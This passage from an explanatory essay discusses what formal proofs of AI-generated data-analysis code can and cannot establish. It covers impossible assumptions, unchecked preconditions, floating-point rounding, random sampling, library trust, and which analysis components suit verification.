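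Impossible assumptions are harder to notice. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a model that had to formalise the false statement that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$. The correct value is $9 \times 5 = 45$. The model declared $x$ to be a whole number, but no whole number satisfies $3^x = 5$. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

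A similar problem can arise when an analysis runs on data that the proof doesn't cover. Suppose a verified function requires rates between 0 and 1, but the file stores them as 10 and 4. Dafny's compiled code doesn't normally check `requires` lines when ordinary Python code calls it, so the program around the function has to check those conditions and stop if any are false.

### A verified weighted mean

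Dividing the result of `Unemployed` by the total labour force gives the national rate. A model could prove that a function returns this weighted mean for any two lists of equal length with a positive total weight. The proof would rule out skipped regions and mismatched rows.

The proof would not establish that `n` should be the labour force, because Dafny treats `n` only as a list of numbers. If the agent passes in each region's population, the function correctly returns the population-weighted mean, which was 5.5% in the earlier example instead of 4.6%. Giving labour force and population different types would let software reject the swap, but somebody would still have to assign the right type to each column, because no proof about the program can show that a column labelled `labour_force` contains the labour force.

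As with tests, if the model misinterprets the question, its `ensures` line will specify the wrong result, and the checker will accept a program that returns 7%.

### Rounding, randomness and libraries

Dafny's `real` numbers are exact, but most analysis code uses *floating-point* numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits and round the rest. Two formulas that are equal in algebra can therefore give different results. The variance of a list, for example, is the average of the squares minus the square of the average:

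$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_i x_i^2 - \bar{x}^2.$$

A program that computes population variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean can be proved correct if the proof treats numbers as exact. In standard floating-point arithmetic, the same program returns 2 for the values 100,000,000, 100,000,001 and 100,000,002, whose variance is about 0.67. The squares have 17 digits, and rounding destroys the small difference between the two terms.

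Rounding error also caused NumPy's Wald sampler to return negative values. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues traced these values to a subtraction of nearly equal numbers, and their new formula reduced the relative error by nearly ten orders of magnitude. A proof that assumed exact arithmetic would probably have missed this bug too.

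A proof can instead set a limit on the rounding error. When a program adds $m$ positive numbers one after another, the relative error is at most about $(m-1) \times 1.1 \times 10^{-16}$. For 3,000 counties that is less than one part in a trillion, which is too small to matter for an unemployment rate. Such limits are much harder to derive for a long chain of calculations, and they can be too loose to be useful.

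Random sampling poses a different problem, because no single output shows whether a sampler is correct. A proof can show that a sampler produces the right distribution if its random numbers are perfectly random. Real programs use a deterministic generator that only imitates randomness, so this assumption is never strictly true. A proof can also show that a 95% confidence interval contains the true value 95% of the time under stated assumptions about the data, but it can't show that a survey's data met those assumptions.

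Most analyses also rely on large libraries such as pandas and NumPy. Any proof about a program that calls them depends on assumptions about what each function does, and those assumptions may be wrong for the installed version. The software that runs a verified program can also have bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzz testing a verified version of the compression library zlib exposed a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs.

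Sometimes it is enough to verify a short program that checks the library's output. If a library solves a set of equations, for example, the checker can substitute the solution back in and measure the error. The user then doesn't have to trust the thousands of lines of code that found the solution.

### Which parts of an analysis to prove

Proof works best for code with a clear job that many analyses share.

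| Part | What a proof can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| File parser | Saving a table and reading it back gives the same table | Whether the file holds what its labels say |
| Join | Each row of the first table appears once, if no key repeats in the second | Which column identifies a region |
| Unit conversion | A 13 TeV collision becomes two beams of 6,500 GeV | Whether the user meant 13 TeV as the total |
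| Numerical routine | The rounding error stays below a stated limit | Whether this is the right quantity to calculate |
| Statistical model | The estimates solve the model's equations | Whether the model suits the data and the question |

The join in the table would have prevented the duplicated region that raised the unemployment rate to 5.1%, if the program had also checked the list of offices for repeated keys.

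### Will proofs spread to data work?

Kleppmann argues that proof, once too expensive for most software, could be used more widely if models make it cheap, because people could then ask for a proof instead of reviewing generated code line by line. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thinks AI has already brought verification into the mainstream. But he objects to calling software "formally verified" without naming the property that was proved and listing the proof's assumptions, because readers can no longer assume that an expert spent years choosing the property.

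Keles also expects proof to work less well the closer software gets to its users, because a database has precise rules but no formula defines a good user interface. In a data analysis, the parser is like the database, and the choice of what to measure is more like the interface. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, similarly argue that now that proofs are easier to produce, the difficulty has moved to writing specifications. They cite one agent whose formal statements of graduate-level mathematics compiled 89.5% of the time but had the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time.

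Verified code will probably reach data work through shared libraries first. A company can prove a join correct once and reuse it across analyses, and the analysts don't need to read the proof. A full proof is rarely worth the effort for a one-off question, since the serious errors tend to be in the choice of data and estimand. Writing the specification can still help, because a user who reads "weighted by labour force" in the `ensures` line, or notices that it's missing, can correct the analysis before it runs.
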